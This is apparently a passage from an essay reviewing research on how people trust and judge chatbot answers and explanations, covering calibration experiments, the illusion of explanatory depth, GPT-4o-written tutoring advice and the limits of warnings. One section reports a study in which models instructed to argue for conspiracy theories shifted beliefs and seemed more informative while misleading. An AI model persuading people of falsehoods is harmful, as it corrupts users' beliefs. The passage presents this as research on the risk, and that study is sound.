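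Warmth seems to have a similar effect. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that warmth made people agree more often with a chatbot's wrong answers. But *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin) reports that politeness made people less susceptible to a chatbot's errors on a difficult quiz. A polite reply can be quite formal, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but they make it risky to treat every friendly style as misleading.

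Wrong advice can also make people more confident. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* (2026), asking about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People who received mistaken advice from the AI were right a third as often as those without it, and more than twice as confident. Taking advice about a detail you can't remember is reasonable, since the adviser may well know it, but the extra confidence is harder to justify.

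Most of these experiments used short answers, but *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations. In it, 3,996 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed people's beliefs substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for arguing against the theory. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than people who heard the case against it did.

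The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief and greatly improved the mock social media posts that people wrote afterwards, while arguments for the theory had little effect on the posts. But the ratings count against treating readers' impressions as evidence of understanding, because the models came across as better informants when they were following instructions to mislead.

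### What readers can tell from an explanation

A style can raise readers' trust in every answer and still leave them able to tell good answers from bad. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by showing 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asking how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which the readers couldn't see.

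GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia questions. The table uses two measures from the section on stated confidence: calibration error, where lower is better, and AUROC, where higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's own probabilities | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
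| Calibration error: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC: model's own probabilities | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would trust the right one more about 59% or 60% of the time. The models' probabilities contained much more information than the explanations conveyed.

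Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may explain some of that. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the model was unsure. GPT-4o-mini got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions, so a reader who correctly expected 85% accuracy on trivia in general would have overestimated it on the selected questions. This can't explain all of the overestimation, because PaLM 2 was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full test (51%), and its readers had the largest calibration error.

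In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest were bare statements of about nine words, which gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People trusted the long explanations more than the short ones, and the short ones more than the bare statements. But they were no better at spotting wrong answers with a long explanation (AUROC 0.54) than with a bare statement (0.57).

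Most of these readers couldn't check the multiple-choice answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not reliably better judges of the model. A physicist might be a better judge of an explanation about colliding carts, but the experiment didn't recruit specialists.

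Readers did much better when the wording matched the model's probabilities, so that "I am not sure" came with answers to which the model had given a low probability. The third and sixth rows of the table show the improvement. Steyvers and colleagues got these figures without a new experiment, by keeping only the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to match. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same ratings, which inflates the result. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUROC 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations.

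Matched wording helped because readers trusted an answer less when its explanation expressed doubt. It didn't make them better at judging the reasoning, and their own answers were no more accurate. Matching also depends on the model having a good estimate of its own accuracy.

### People's own explanations

People overrate the models' understanding, and they also overrate their own. Psychologists call the latter the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterward, they rated their understanding lower.

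The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests one possible reason: people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. Someone who has often paired a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may feel they know how Bluetooth works without being able to say anything about radio waves.

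Human explanation is an awkward standard for models. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes laypeople's explanatory understanding as remarkably coarse, with many gaps and frequent inconsistencies, and notes recent views that scientists may not be so different. A model that gives a patchy account of how a zipper works may be doing no worse than most people. Most people would also fail a test that demands a complete mechanism, so the results mean little without human scores, which the potemkin benchmark lacks.

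But the illusion also supports asking people to explain themselves. People find out that they don't understand a zipper when they get stuck explaining it, and listeners notice too. A model is much less likely to get stuck. The system that answered "sugar cube" to the coffee-bean riddle gave an explanation for every line. So asking for an explanation exposes a lack of understanding far more reliably in a person than in a model.

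It is less certain how much trying to explain a subject reveals about someone's understanding of that subject in particular. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) found that explaining one thing also exposes people's illusion of understanding unrelated things. Part of the drop in people's ratings of their own understanding may therefore be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a specific gap. The quality of their explanations and their answers to questions that depend on the mechanism are better evidence of understanding than how they feel afterwards.

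Readers of a chatbot's explanation don't go through any of this, because the chatbot does the explaining. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that easier access to outside answers will make people feel they understand more deeply than they do, because they may mistake what they can easily look up for what they know, and a shallow explanation for a deep one. This is a prediction, but it fits the experiment on film details, in which advice raised confidence and lowered accuracy.

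### Explanations that help whatever their author understands

A model's explanations can still be useful. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) reports that advice written by GPT-4o improved beginners' scores for replying to pupils' mistakes, even though GPT-4o was the model that could define a rhyme scheme but not follow it.

Experts often can't explain how they do what they do. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 short conversations in which a pupil makes a maths mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked it to identify the thinking behind the experts' replies, and it listed eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking probing questions. For comparison, they used a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with four expert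 tutors.

The researchers then asked each of 456 people who had never tutored maths to reply to five pupils' mistakes, with one of several sets of guidance or none. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below experts on average. With the framework from the interviews, the gap was 0.43 points. With GPT-4o's eight steps, the novices scored about the same as the experts (0.09 points higher).

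The paper's title claims rather more than these results support. GPT-4o's eight steps clearly beat the experts' framework on caring (by 0.82 points), but not on usefulness. The steps told novices to start by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of them opened with something like "Good try". When the researchers had GPT-4o condense its advice into three steps, like the experts' framework, the advantage disappeared (the gap was 0.46). The format of the advice may therefore have mattered as much as any insight into how experts think.

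The same model also wrote the advice and marked the results. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of experienced tutors overall (rank correlation 0.71), but less well on usefulness (0.54). Grok, a model from xAI, produced a similar pattern of scores. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more, and a warm reply might score highly without teaching them anything.

Even with these reservations, the novices gained from the advice. But they would have gained just as much from the same eight steps printed on a card, and a card has no understanding, so the benefit to a reader can't show that the author understood. A reader's confusion doesn't show that the author lacked understanding either, since an expert can give a confusing lecture.

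Another part of the study does give evidence about the model. GPT-4o's own replies to pupils scored 0.72 points higher with its extracted steps in the prompt than with no guidance, so in this case it could act on what it had explained. Generic tutoring tips from two university web pages raised its overall score about as much, but the replies based on them scored 0.40 and 0.60 points lower on usefulness than those based on the extracted steps. GPT-4o had apparently learned something specific to correcting maths mistakes, as well as how to reply politely.

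### Warnings, checks and corrections

A warning is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't seem to do much. Liao and Sundar gave some people a small icon saying that the information might be wrong, others a button they could click to check it, and others a button they had to click before continuing. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half clicked when checking was optional.

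People who chose to check may have been more sceptical from the start, so comparing them with people who didn't check may exaggerate the button's effect. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry doesn't give separate results for it. The chatbot's answers were also always wrong, so a check that made people distrust everything would have looked like a complete success. A better experiment would include true answers and measure whether people still believed them.

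Yazan and colleagues found that people kept relying on a chatbot's answers even when they had access to fact-checking tools. Some people always checked the answers, and others never did. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though they may also have been more careful in other ways. Asking a second model is also a weaker check if both models learned the same mistake.

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a later correction reversed the effect of a model's arguments for a conspiracy. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made those arguments far less effective, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to make them. These safeguards also protect readers who never check what they are told. However, they only work against falsehoods that the model can identify as false, so they would not stop it from giving a mistaken answer such as "sugar cube" as if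 it were correct.
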